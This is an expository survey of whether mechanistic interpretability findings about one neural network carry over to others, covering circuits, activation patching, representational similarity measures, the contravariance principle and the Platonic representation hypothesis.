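# Do explanations of one neural network hold for others? Shared mechanisms and the contravariance principle

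## What it means for a finding about one network to hold in another

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how the parts inside a trained neural network produce its outputs. A typical result is that certain parts of one network, connected in a certain way, do a certain job. Researchers usually hope the explanation also covers networks they have not examined, such as the same design trained a second time, a larger model of the same family, or a model of another design altogether. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what would justify extending an explanation from one model to another. The answer depends a good deal on which of several senses of "the same" applies to the two networks.

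### Layers, units, features and circuits

A neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of a list of numbers and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Each resulting number is the activity of one unit, or neuron, and the whole list feeds the next layer. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the outputs fit the data. The random starting point is called the seed. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce networks with the same design and training data but different weights.

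A layer's representation of an input is the pattern of activity that the input produces in that layer. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, arrange the representations of N inputs in a table with N rows and D columns, where D is the number of units in the layer. Each row holds the layer's response to one input, and each column holds one unit's activity across all the inputs. Every score for comparing representations below starts from two such tables, made with the same inputs in the same order.

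A feature is a property of the input that a unit, or a direction in a layer's activity, represents. A direction is a weighted sum of units. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found units in the image classifier InceptionV1 that each respond to curves of one orientation and together cover the full circle. Other units respond to several different things, such as one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. This is one reason researchers study directions as well as single units.

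A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with their connections, that carries out a given behaviour. In InceptionV1, for example, curve detectors receive strong positive weights from simpler curve detectors one layer earlier, and these weights are arranged along a curve. The circuit therefore detects a curve by checking whether many short arcs line up. This is its algorithm, the steps it performs described without reference to its components.

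Language models predict the next word or word fragment of a text. Most use a design called the transformer, in which researchers usually work with larger components. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, while MLP blocks process each position separately. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), defines a circuit as a set of such components, called nodes, and the edges along which information flows between them.

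### How researchers find a circuit and check it

A crude way to test whether a component matters is to set its activity to zero, or to its average over a dataset, and see whether the behaviour breaks. But a component may matter for many reasons. To complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", a model must register that the text is English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum, and removing a component disturbs all of these at once.

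Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend swapping activity between two inputs instead. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activity of every component, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one component's activity with its saved Louvre value. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", that component carries information about the landmark. The researcher repeats this for each component. Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, the experiment doesn't pick out components that register only that the text is in English or about a location. The choice of the second prompt therefore determines which components the experiment can detect.

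The result also depends on the direction of copying. Copying activity from the run on the original prompt (the clean run) into the run on the altered prompt (the corrupted run) tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. If a behaviour needs two components at once, restoring only one does not bring the behaviour back, but corrupting either one breaks it. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one brings the behaviour back, and corrupting only one does not break it.

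Real models contain such redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables the head that normally performs the task. In one study, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. So two teams could report different circuits for two models only because they patched in opposite directions.

Once a researcher has a candidate circuit, the usual check is to leave it intact, replace the activity of everything else, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Mueller and colleagues define this quantity, faithfulness, as

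f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures the behaviour, typically as the gap between the model's scores for two competing answers. N is the full network, C is the network with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. Suppose "Rome" scores 3 points above "Paris" in the full network, 3 points below it with every component replaced, and 2.4 points above it with only the circuit intact. Then f = (2.4 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.9. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full network on this measure. Values above 1 can occur because some excluded components may have been lowering the right answer's score relative to the other answer's.

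A circuit's size is partly the researcher's choice, since most methods rank components by importance and keep those above a cut-off. Mueller and colleagues therefore compute faithfulness for circuits ranging from 0.1% of the network to all of it, and report the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a high faithfulness score does not establish that the circuit is the smallest one that works, and that the score covers only the kind of prompt the researcher used. Two models can each have a highly faithful circuit for a task without having the same circuit.

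### Levels of sameness

Outputs are the most obvious thing to compare. Two networks agree at this level if they give the same answers to the same inputs, though in practice this covers only the inputs somebody tested. Klabunde and colleagues warn that close agreement may only reflect easy inputs, and that unusual inputs tend to reveal differences.

Networks with the same outputs may or may not run the same algorithm. A common test case is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a competent model completes with "Mary". One network might rule out the repeated name, John, while another might rule out the position where that name first appeared. Patching in activations from a prompt with the two names in swapped positions could distinguish these algorithms. Trott lists other ways two circuits might correspond, including similarities in their depth, when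 they appear in training, how they connect to other components, and which region of weight space they occupy.

For representations there are two standards, which Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, state precisely. Write z_A(x) and z_B(x) for the activity that input x produces in a layer of network A and a layer of network B. The layers have linear alignment ("weak alignment" in their terms) if there is a matrix T and a constant vector c such that

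z_B(x) = T z_A(x) + c for every input x

where the map must not send two different patterns of A to the same pattern of B. They have axis alignment ("strong alignment") if the units also pair off, so that each unit of B equals its partner in A up to a scale factor. Axis alignment is a special case of linear alignment, in which the map only reorders and rescales.

The strictest standard would ask for identical weights, and it is too strict to be useful. Consider a network with one hidden layer, whose output is

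f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + …

where σ is the nonlinear function, w and b are a hidden unit's incoming weights and offset, and a holds its outgoing weights. Exchange units 1 and 2 along with everything attached to them. The lists of weights now differ, but the sum has the same terms in another order, so the output is unchanged for every possible input. This is permutation symmetry. A layer of only ten distinct units has 3,628,800 orderings, all of which compute the same function.

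The survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, collects many more such symmetries. With ReLU, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's output unchanged. Inside an attention head, one can transform one of the weight matrices by any invertible matrix if another undoes the change. Trott notes that, as a result, a transformer head's number within its layer is arbitrary. There is no reason to expect "layer 3, head 1" in one training run to correspond to layer 3, head 1 in another.

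Some of the difference between two sets of weights therefore comes only from the order of the units, which one can try to remove. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) reordered the units of one trained network to match those of another. They could then move in a straight line between the weights of two independently trained image classifiers without the error rising along the way. The paper also gives a counterexample in which no reordering achieves this.

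Agreement at one of these levels guarantees agreement at another only in some cases. Identical weights guarantee everything else, and axis alignment guarantees linear alignment. But two networks with matching activity in one layer can differ in what later layers do with it. Conversely, in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) constructed networks that compute exactly the same function even though the similarities they assign to pairs of inputs are nearly uncorrelated.

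### One example: the same activity, rotated

Let a layer of network A have two units, a₁ and a₂, which are uncorrelated and vary equally. Network B holds the same activity rotated by 45 degrees:

b₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and b₂ = (a₂ − a₁)/√2

A linear map takes A to B exactly, and another takes B back to A, with a₁ = (b₁ − b₂)/√2 and a₂ = (b₁ + b₂)/√2. But each unit of B is an even mixture of both units of A, so any pairing of a single unit in A with one in B gives a correlation of size 1/√2, or about 0.71.

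Suppose now that a₁ is a curve detector. Both networks then have a direction in this layer that encodes curves, but only A has a unit that detects them. Whether the finding carries over to B depends on whether the researcher meant that the layer has such a unit or such a direction.

In a purely linear network, the next layer can undo a rotation of this kind. ReLU, however, acts on each unit separately, so the choice of axes affects its output. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) directly tested this by applying a random rotation to the internal activity of an image classifier with 92% accuracy, then retraining the network. The retraining failed to undo the rotation, and accuracy fell significantly.

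The axes matter within one network, but this does not imply that two networks settle on the same axes. Two studies together suggest that they partly do. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) compared image classifiers that differed only in their seed, and rotated one network's activity by increasing amounts. Units matched best with no rotation and steadily less well as the rotation grew, which suggests that the two networks share some preference for particular axes. But the 2023 study of privileged bases found that units match less well between two trained networks than between two untrained ones, except when the layers are very narrow. These results are compatible because the first study's baseline is a rotated copy of a trained network, while the second's is a pair of untrained networks.

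### The scores that researchers use

Most of the experimental evidence on convergence comes as a similarity score, and each score is blind to certain differences.

Linear regression predicts each unit in one layer from all the units in the other, and the score is the share of variance explained. This measure is asymmetric because a layer that encodes more information may perfectly predict one that encodes less, but not the other way round. When the predicting layer has more units than there are inputs, a linear map can fit almost anything, so a good fit is informative only on inputs that weren't used to fit the map.

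Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, makes no attempt to match units. For each network it lists how far apart the layer places every pair of inputs, and then it correlates the two lists, usually by rank. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) follows a similar idea, with similarities in place of distances. If X and Y are the two activity tables, with each column shifted to have mean zero, the linear version is

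CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Neighbour overlap compares only the local structure of two representations. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) defines it as the fraction of each input's k nearest neighbours that the two representations share, averaged over inputs. It does not capture exact distances or the arrangement of inputs that lie far apart.

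One-to-one unit matching pairs each unit in a layer of one network with a different unit in a layer of another, choosing the pairs that make the correlations as high as possible, and reports the average correlation. Li and colleagues (2015) applied it to pairs of trained image networks in *Convergent Learning*. Many units had a clear partner, most often in the first and fifth convolutional layers and less often in the layers between. They also saw that the method can mislead when two networks have different numbers of units for the same job. If one has six and the other has five, the sixth unit is paired with an almost unrelated one.

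A second toy case helps separate the scores. B has the same two units as A, unrotated, but the first is ten times as strong. Every unit then has a perfect partner in the other network, but the distances between inputs change a great deal.

| Score | Differences it ignores | 45° rotation | Tenfold stretch of one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, A to B | any invertible linear change to A | 1 | 1 |
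| RSA, with Euclidean distances | rotation, uniform scaling, anything that keeps the ranking of distances | 1 | below 1 |
| Linear CKA | rotation, uniform scaling | 1 | 0.71 |
| Neighbour overlap | anything that keeps each input's set of nearest neighbours | 1 | usually below 1 |
| One-to-one unit matching | order of units, positive scaling of each unit | 0.71 | 1 |

A similarity of 0.71 between two networks means very little unless the reader knows which similarity measure was used. Some measures give values well above zero even for unrelated networks.

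### Why the question matters

Researchers need to transfer circuits between models because circuits are hard to find in each one. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, describe current methods as computationally demanding and specific to one model, and note that most direct searches have used models of around 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) or fewer. A study of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla is a rare exception. The four open models in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark range from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama-3.1, with 8 billion. GPT-2 Small, among the most studied models, gets 92% of the Mary-and-John sentences right but only 6% of some very simple multiple-choice questions. Mueller and colleagues caution that it may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models.

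Trott observes that researchers study particular model instances, each a combination of an architecture, an initialization and a dataset, and that the field has not agreed on what a representative sample would be. If a circuit has been found in only one training run, researchers can't tell from that result how much of it is due to the random seed.

According to Olah and colleagues, if the same features and circuits recur everywhere, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of them. If they mostly do not, the field would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

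There are four current views on whether a finding about one network holds in another. According to the contravariance principle of Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, the harder the task, the smaller and less dispersed the set of systems that solve it, so capable systems should resemble each other. The Platonic representation hypothesis is that models trained on different kinds of data come to share representations because they all represent the same reality. Olah and colleagues' universality hypothesis is that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. The fourth view is based on degeneracy, the variety of internal solutions among networks that perform a task equally well. On this view, an explanation may be correct for one network and wrong for another that behaves identically.

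## The view that hard tasks leave few solutions

Some image classifiers trained only to label photographs, with no brain data, also predict the activity of neurons in a monkey's brain. Cao and Yamins (2021) argue in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* that this is because recognising objects is so hard that any system able to do it, evolved or trained, has to work in much the same way. This argument applies the contravariance principle to vision. The principle comes from the second of the work's two parts, published in Cognitive Systems Research as *Explanatory models in neuroscience, Part 2* (2024).

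### Networks that predict neurons they never saw

The classifiers are deep convolutional networks trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They apply the same small filters at every position in an image and repeat this over several layers. The brain system is the ventral visual pathway, a chain of areas running from V1, where many neurons respond to edges, through V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), whose activity supports object recognition. Researchers show the same images to a network and a monkey, then fit each neuron's firing rate as a weighted sum of the unit activations in one layer. In Part 1, Cao and Yamins report that upper layers best predict IT, accounting for about half the variance, while middle layers best predict V4 and early layers best predict V1.

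The fitting alone doesn't explain how well the trained network predicts IT. The same procedure gave worse predictions from untrained networks, from shallower ones, from the wrong layers of the trained network and from neurons in other brain areas. It also did worse with idealised models that had perfect knowledge of each object's category. So knowing an object's category isn't enough to predict IT as well as the trained network does, and it helps to have a system that works out the category from pixels.

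Cao and Yamins explain the match by treating evolution and training as two searches over the same kind of landscape. Each point is one setting of a system's parameters, and its height is how well the system performs with that setting. If the landscape has a single peak, every successful search ends near it, and any solution must have the features found there. If there are many peaks far apart, where a search ends depends mostly on accidents of history. For a given type of architecture, the task determines the shape of the landscape.

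V1 gives a small example of explanation by constraint. In the 1990s Olshausen and Field trained a one-layer network to transmit images using as little activity as possible, and it learned filters resembling V1's edge detectors. According to Cao and Yamins, the early layers of deep object-recognition networks predict V1's responses even better. They infer that these responses are partly shaped by the requirements of later stages of vision. The harder goal gave the better model, as they would expect, but some of the improvement may come from the deep network's richer architecture.

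### From harder tasks to similar systems

The argument starts from a definition. Task A is harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. Writing S(A) for the set of systems that solve A,

A is harder than B if S(A) ⊆ S(B)

A therefore has no more solutions than B. Cao and Yamins call the principle a tautology because more constraints, all else equal, mean fewer systems that satisfy them.

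Their thought experiment compares sorting real photographs into 1,000 categories with telling two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background. A great many networks could do the second task, for example by measuring the length of an outline, counting corners or checking whether a particular pixel is dark. Almost none of these tricks would help with a photograph of a dog half hidden behind a chair.

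The example fits the definition only loosely. A network whose outputs are 1,000 object names has no output for "square", so it doesn't strictly solve the shape task until someone adds and trains a new output. The definition also leaves most pairs of tasks unranked. Translating French and playing chess are both hard, but a system that can do one may not be able to do the other, so neither counts as harder. So we can't use the principle to predict whether two chess programs should resemble each other more than two translators do.

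The last step in the argument is that the few solutions to a hard task will be similar. Cao and Yamins argue that a system is unlikely to succeed at a hard task unless it has the right functional components in the right arrangement. Any two systems that succeed will therefore be alike in the ways that matter to the task, though they may differ in others. Cao and Yamins compare this to fins, which evolved separately in several lineages of swimming animals and share the features that help with swimming but differ in their details.

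### Fewer solutions need not be closer together

This last step does not follow from the definition. For example, if the whole numbers 1 to 10 represent the solutions to an easy task, and the distance between two solutions is the difference between their numbers, the average distance between two different solutions is about 3.7. A harder task that leaves only 1 and 10 raises the average to 9, while one that leaves only 5 and 6 lowers it to 1. If the harder task removes solutions at random, the expected average stays at 3.7.

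Cao and Yamins use "dispersion" to mean how large and variable the set of successful parameter settings can be. If dispersion is the largest distance between solutions, the definition guarantees that a harder task never increases it, since a subset can't contain a more distant pair than the full set, but a harder task may not reduce it either. The definition doesn't guarantee anything about the distance between two typical solutions, which is what matters to someone hoping to apply a finding from one network to another. Distance also can't mean distance between weights, because permutation symmetry puts networks that compute the same function far apart, however hard the task is.

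Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, make the same distinction in the study of movement. One of their examples is a simulated spinal circuit that bends an elbow using two opposing muscles. Many sets of commands produce the same movement, but fewer work for a demanding movement near the arm's limit. The contravariance principle would suggest that these solutions vary little. Paclet and Duprat object that the number of solutions doesn't determine how varied they are, since a few very different solutions contain more variety than many nearly identical ones. One could also expect more variety in a demanding movement, because it may engage the whole circuit and so draw on more of its different parts.

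They propose to measure variety for each movement, then remove parts of the circuit and see which movements disappear. The result would favour the contravariance principle if the lost movements had the least variety, and would favour the rival expectation if they had the most. Nobody has yet run this test. Their measure concerns the parts of one circuit, so the result would bear only indirectly on separately trained networks. They also describe a suggestive result from a 2004 search through about twenty million simulated versions of a rhythm-generating circuit in crustaceans. Only about 2% met all fifteen criteria, yet the connection strengths in those versions ranged over two orders of magnitude.

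The best reply on behalf of Cao and Yamins is that tasks do not rule out solutions arbitrarily. A task rules out a system when the system fails on some input, often because it lacks a feature that the input requires. If every system without a certain feature fails, all the remaining systems have that feature, and each further requirement of this kind gives them something else in common. The numbers 1 and 10 seem so far apart only because the example leaves out why they remained.

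But a requirement can often be met in more than one way, as the two algorithms for the sentence about Mary and John show. A harder test may eliminate every network that uses neither algorithm and still leave two groups, one for each. So the inference also depends on the premise that the demands of hard tasks can usually be met in only one way. This is a claim about particular tasks and architectures, and no definition of "harder" can establish it. Yamins and Nayebi themselves describe the original notions of difficulty and solution-set size as mathematically unspecific, and their own mathematical version of the principle adds conditions, such as that neither network has redundant units.

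### What counts as similar

The argument can also go wrong if two systems need only be alike in "functionally relevant ways", because a defender could then dismiss any difference as irrelevant. Part 1 guards against this with a standard that does not depend on the outcome.

The standard builds on the model-to-mechanism mapping (3M) of the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver. Under 3M, a model explains a phenomenon when its variables correspond to parts and activities of the real mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) notes that this may be too restrictive for computational neuroscience, since it appears to require a fairly direct match between components. Cao and Yamins propose a version called 3M++, which allows more abstraction but adds two requirements.

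The model must run, producing the behaviour in question when given new inputs of the kind the real system receives. This limits how much detail a modeller can leave out. A diagram with one box per brain area may be informative, but it can't be run on an image to distinguish a dog from a chair.

The model must also map onto a brain by the same kind of transformation that maps one brain onto another. Researchers need such a transformation to compare monkeys because no two have identical neurons. For V4 and IT, they commonly use a linear map, which predicts each neuron in one animal from the neurons in the same area of another. If two monkeys can't be matched more closely than this, it would be unreasonable to demand a unit-by-unit match between a monkey and a network. Likewise, a model need only predict an animal's neurons as accurately as another animal's neurons do.

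Which transformation to allow is an empirical question. Neurons in the retina may correspond almost one to one between animals. In IT, even linear maps are probably somewhat too loose, because they can change the proportion of neurons that respond to faces, which is a stable property of the area. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) look for the strictest class of functions that accurately maps responses between animals, then use that class to map in both directions between a model and a brain.

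Some accurate models fail the 3M++ test. One group trained a seven-layer network to reproduce the input and output of a single cortical neuron. The network predicts the neuron's output well, but its layers do not correspond to anything inside the cell. An enormous network with a single hidden layer could in principle approximate whatever a deep one computes, but it would not map onto a chain of brain areas the way one monkey's areas map onto another's. Cao and Yamins judge that deep convolutional networks pass, though these networks still leave some of the predictable activity unexplained.

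In comparisons between artificial networks, the natural counterpart of a second monkey is a second training run of the same design from a different random seed. One would measure how closely the two runs match, and under what transformation, before asking whether a different model matches less well.

Something may pass this test and still not be the kind of explanation many interpretability researchers want. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes from the algorithm it uses and the hardware that runs it. Cao and Yamins doubt that brains or trained networks have a concise algorithm made of steps with clear meanings. On their view, two networks could have closely matching activity and have been shaped by the same causes, even though nobody could write down a short procedure that both follow.

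### The no-miracles argument

If a network passes the test, that is evidence of a shared mechanism only if the test is hard to pass. Cao and Yamins borrow this idea from a debate about whether successful scientific theories are true. Realists argue that if our theories were badly wrong, their success at prediction would be a miracle. Cao and Yamins accept that this argument is controversial in general, but they think it works for predictions that are hard to get right. Their example, from the philosopher Ronald Giere, is the structure of DNA. Watson and Crick's model predicted a particular pattern of spots on an X-ray photograph, which would have been unlikely if the molecule had a very different structure.

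Much depends on the second condition, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a network that shares the brain's mechanism has a 90% chance of predicting the brain's neurons well, and a network that doesn't has a 1% chance. Someone who began with even odds should be 99% confident of a shared mechanism after seeing a good prediction. If networks with a different mechanism succeed 30% of the time, that confidence should be only 75%. Someone who began by giving a shared mechanism a 1% chance would end below 50% even if networks with a different mechanism succeed only 1% of the time.

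Critics dispute that second condition. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) relays an argument by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues that the evidence for human-like object recognition in these networks is remarkably weak, because researchers have not tested the claim severely. A severe test is one that a claim would probably fail if it were false, which is close to what Cao and Yamins mean by a difficult prediction. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether the neural data meet this standard. The failed controls, such as the untrained networks, are good evidence that not every network can predict the neural data, but they do not rule out a well-trained network that predicts neurons while recognising objects by different means from the brain.

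There are signs that this happens. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, by Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, cites the finding that such networks rely on texture to classify objects, which critics take as evidence that they don't categorise as people do. It also cites a 2022 experiment in which Sexton and Love translated brain activity into a network's activity and checked how well the network then categorised images. Even activity from early visual areas reproduced the network's performance only when they mapped it to a high layer. This casts doubt on the claim that early layers correspond to early visual areas.

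Cao and Yamins attribute mismatches of this kind to a difference in tasks. The networks learn from an artificial collection of labelled photographs, while primates evolved to get around in the world, and different tasks should produce different solutions. This explanation is reasonable, but it would also excuse almost any failure. It becomes testable if researchers say beforehand which change to the training task should remove which mismatch.

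Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, describe another doubt, raised by the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta. She thinks neuroscience faces a trade-off between models that predict well and models that people can understand. Even written out in full, she argues, a trained network's equations would have too many nonlinear terms for anyone to grasp. Crook and Kästner reply that a model can be hard to understand and still help scientists understand the thing it models. One way is through the contravariance principle, which can explain why a system has the features it has even when nobody can follow every step of its working. That explanation depends on how good the evidence is that the task forces those features.

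Colaço and colleagues take no side on whether such networks explain the visual system. They consider the question ill-posed until someone specifies what is to be explained and which features of the model are meant to explain it. The same is true of whether explanations transfer between artificial networks. For example, a finding about the order of processing stages might carry over even if a finding about individual units does not.

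### When history decides instead

Cao and Yamins distinguish four ways evolution might have arrived at the solution we see. They do not claim that every task has only one solution, or that every feature of a brain exists because a task required it.

| Scenario | Solutions that were possible | What evolved | Should a trained network resemble the brain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | One, reachable by a single path | That one | Yes |
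| Convergent | Several, all similar | Similar solutions in distant lineages | Yes |
| Contingent | Several, quite different | Only one, by historical accident | No |
| Multiple | Several, quite different | Different solutions in different lineages | No |

The unique and contingent scenarios look the same to biologists, who find one solution and no alternatives in both. Even a structure found unchanged across many species may have survived because of limited genes or rigid development, while its task is quite undemanding.

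Researchers can train artificial networks repeatedly from different random seeds, change the design or the task, and see whether a different solution appears. They can't rerun the evolution of the primate eye in this way. But they will find only the solutions that their chosen variations can produce. If nearly all language models are transformers trained on similar text by similar methods, agreement among them could come from those shared choices as easily as from the difficulty of predicting language.

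### Study hard tasks and small networks

Based on this principle, Cao and Yamins recommend starting with the realistic task, both for training networks and for choosing the images shown to animals. This goes against the common experimental practice of reducing a task to its simplest version, working out how a system solves it and then adding complications. They think that practice is likely to cause confusion, because the simple version may have many unrelated solutions, and a model that fits the data may have nothing to do with the brain. Networks may score lower on the realistic task in absolute terms and still be better models.

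When a simple task is unavoidable, they suggest limiting the network's size instead. They expect their approach to work best with networks just large enough for the task, because spare capacity allows more solutions. They cite the fruit fly, in which a small and apparently near-optimal circuit tracks the direction the animal is heading.

Much work on circuits in artificial networks instead uses networks with ample capacity trained on toy problems, so that the results are easy to analyse. By Cao and Yamins' reasoning, two networks are most likely to differ under these conditions, so disagreement between toy networks would be weak evidence about larger systems. Large language models have a far more demanding task than any toy problem, which should narrow the range of solutions, but they also have billions of parameters, which should widen it. The principle as Cao and Yamins state it gives no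 way to tell which effect is stronger.

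## The view that models converge because they describe the same world

A vision model trained only on images and a language model trained only on text can arrange the same things in partly similar ways. If the vision model places a photograph of a harbour near one of a lighthouse, the language model is more likely than chance to place their captions near each other. The contravariance principle doesn't predict this, because neither model can do the other's task. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that it happens because photographs and sentences both come from one world, and a model that predicts either of them well has to capture how that world behaves. They hypothesized that networks with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text) are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name compares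 training data to the shadows in Plato's allegory of the cave, which are all the prisoners can see of real things.

### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect convergence: models learn more tasks, they have more capacity, and training favours simple solutions.

The argument from tasks is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Huh and colleagues credit this argument to Cao and Yamins but apply it differently. Under contravariance, two systems resemble each other because both solve the same hard task, whereas the Platonic hypothesis allows their tasks to differ, provided each is broad enough to require a model of the same world. Huh and colleagues do not expect convergence between narrow systems, such as one that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane.

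Capacity matters because a small network may be unable to express the best representation. Two small networks may then settle on different approximations, while two large ones may both reach the optimum. This seems to contradict Cao and Yamins, who expected spare capacity to allow more solutions and recommended small networks. Huh and colleagues answer that training tends to find the simplest of the many ways a large network can fit the data, and they suppose that this tendency grows with size. Which view is right depends on whether the tendency outweighs the larger number of possible solutions. The tendency also comes from how people train networks, so convergence that it caused would not show that the shared solution was accurate.

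### An idealised world in which convergence follows

For one simple case, Huh and colleagues derived the convergence mathematically. Their imaginary world is a sequence of separate events. Every event produces exactly one picture and one caption, and either is enough to identify the event. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations and learns to distinguish pairs that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. It turns each observation x into a vector f(x) and scores a pair by the inner product of the two vectors. The best possible scores satisfy

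⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of a and b, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. Suppose rain and umbrellas each appear in 10% of moments, and appear together in 5%. They would appear together in only 1% of moments by chance, so the value is log 5, or about 1.6.

In this world, a picture of rain appears as often as a caption about rain, and any two events appear together as often in pictures as in captions. A learner trained on pictures and one trained on captions therefore learn vectors with the same inner products, up to a constant. Once centred, the two sets of vectors can differ only by a rotation or reflection, so the argument shows that they align linearly but not that their axes align.

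Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They built one layout of colours from how often colours occur together in images and took others from language models. Both kinds of layout roughly matched that of human colour perception.

Real observations do not correspond one to one with events. Touch conveys shape but not colour, and a belief in free speech is hard to photograph. Huh and colleagues expected such gaps to limit how far two models can agree. A later theorem by Balestriero and LeCun, described in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026), needs a weaker assumption than one-to-one correspondence. It applies to models that learn to predict the representation of one observation from another. Two such models trained separately on different modalities learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if each training pair consists of two independent observations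 of one scene. Ordinary text rarely supplies such pairs, and Balestriero and LeCun interpret next-word prediction as a version of this training with bad pairs.

Some critics object that it is unclear what models converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models share structure, but points out that a probability distribution over events isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what the "Platonic object" is. The idealised argument gives a definite target, the set of inner products, but Huh and colleagues offered it as only one candidate.

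### The evidence in 2024

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with different designs, objectives and training data. The models that performed well on the largest number of new tasks had similar representations, while the representations of weaker models varied more.

They then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image-caption pair, they found the ten nearest images according to the vision model and the ten nearest captions according to the language model, and measured the overlap between the two sets of neighbours. They reported the best score over all pairs of layers. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Agreement was higher still for CLIP, a vision model trained on images with their captions.

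The highest agreement between the language models and DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions or labels, was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this meant strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain. Much of the dispute in 2026 is about how to interpret that number and the upward trend in agreement.

### Translating between text models without paired examples

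An embedding model turns a text into a single vector so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. Two such models usually give the same text very different vectors. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a translator that learns to convert one model's vectors into the other's from training data that never includes both models' vectors for the same text. The paper presents vec2vec as a test of a stronger version of the Platonic hypothesis, limited to networks with the same objective and modality.

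The translator maps both models' vectors into a common space and from there into either model's space. Jha and colleagues had no correct translations to train it on, so they used indirect requirements. They trained additional networks to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and trained the translator to produce vectors that those networks mistake for real ones. A vector translated into the other space and back must return to its starting point. Translation must also preserve how similar the texts' vectors are to one another. When Jha and colleagues dropped this last requirement in one test, the translator did no better than chance.

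They trained each translator on two separate sets of a million passages, one for each model. They then translated vectors for new texts and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 real vectors belonged to the right text. When they translated from GTE to GTR, which are built on different base networks, the nearest vector was the right one 91% of the time, compared with almost never without translation. Several other pairs reached 100%, but some of these were already compatible. For example, the untranslated vectors of GTE and E5, which share a type of base network, matched perfectly.

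The results were worse on data less like the training data. On medical records, accuracy ranged from 1% to 100% across pairs of models. Translation from text models into CLIP's space was right at most 35% of the time, and at most 1% of the time for two of the five models. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs.

The translator's success is better evidence of a shared overall geometry than any similarity score, because a translator trained without pairs can use only the shapes of the two sets of points. But the translator is nonlinear, so its success does not show that the two sets align linearly. It also works on final embeddings from models trained for much the same purpose, and its weak results with CLIP give little support for a geometry shared between images and text.

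### How much agreement arises by chance

To interpret 0.16, we need to know what unrelated models would score. Gröger and colleagues define "unrelated" by shuffling, so that each image is compared with a random caption. Take one item in a set of n. The vision model selects k neighbours from the other n − 1 items. After shuffling, the language model's k neighbours are in effect a random draw from the same n − 1, so each has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being on the vision model's list. The expected number of shared neighbours is k × k/(n − 1). Dividing by k gives the expected overlap:

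k / (n − 1) = 10 / 1,023 ≈ 0.0098

The score of 0.16 is therefore about sixteen times chance. With shuffled captions, about 91% of items would have no shared neighbour. The formula does not include layer width, so a larger model does not score higher just because it has more units.

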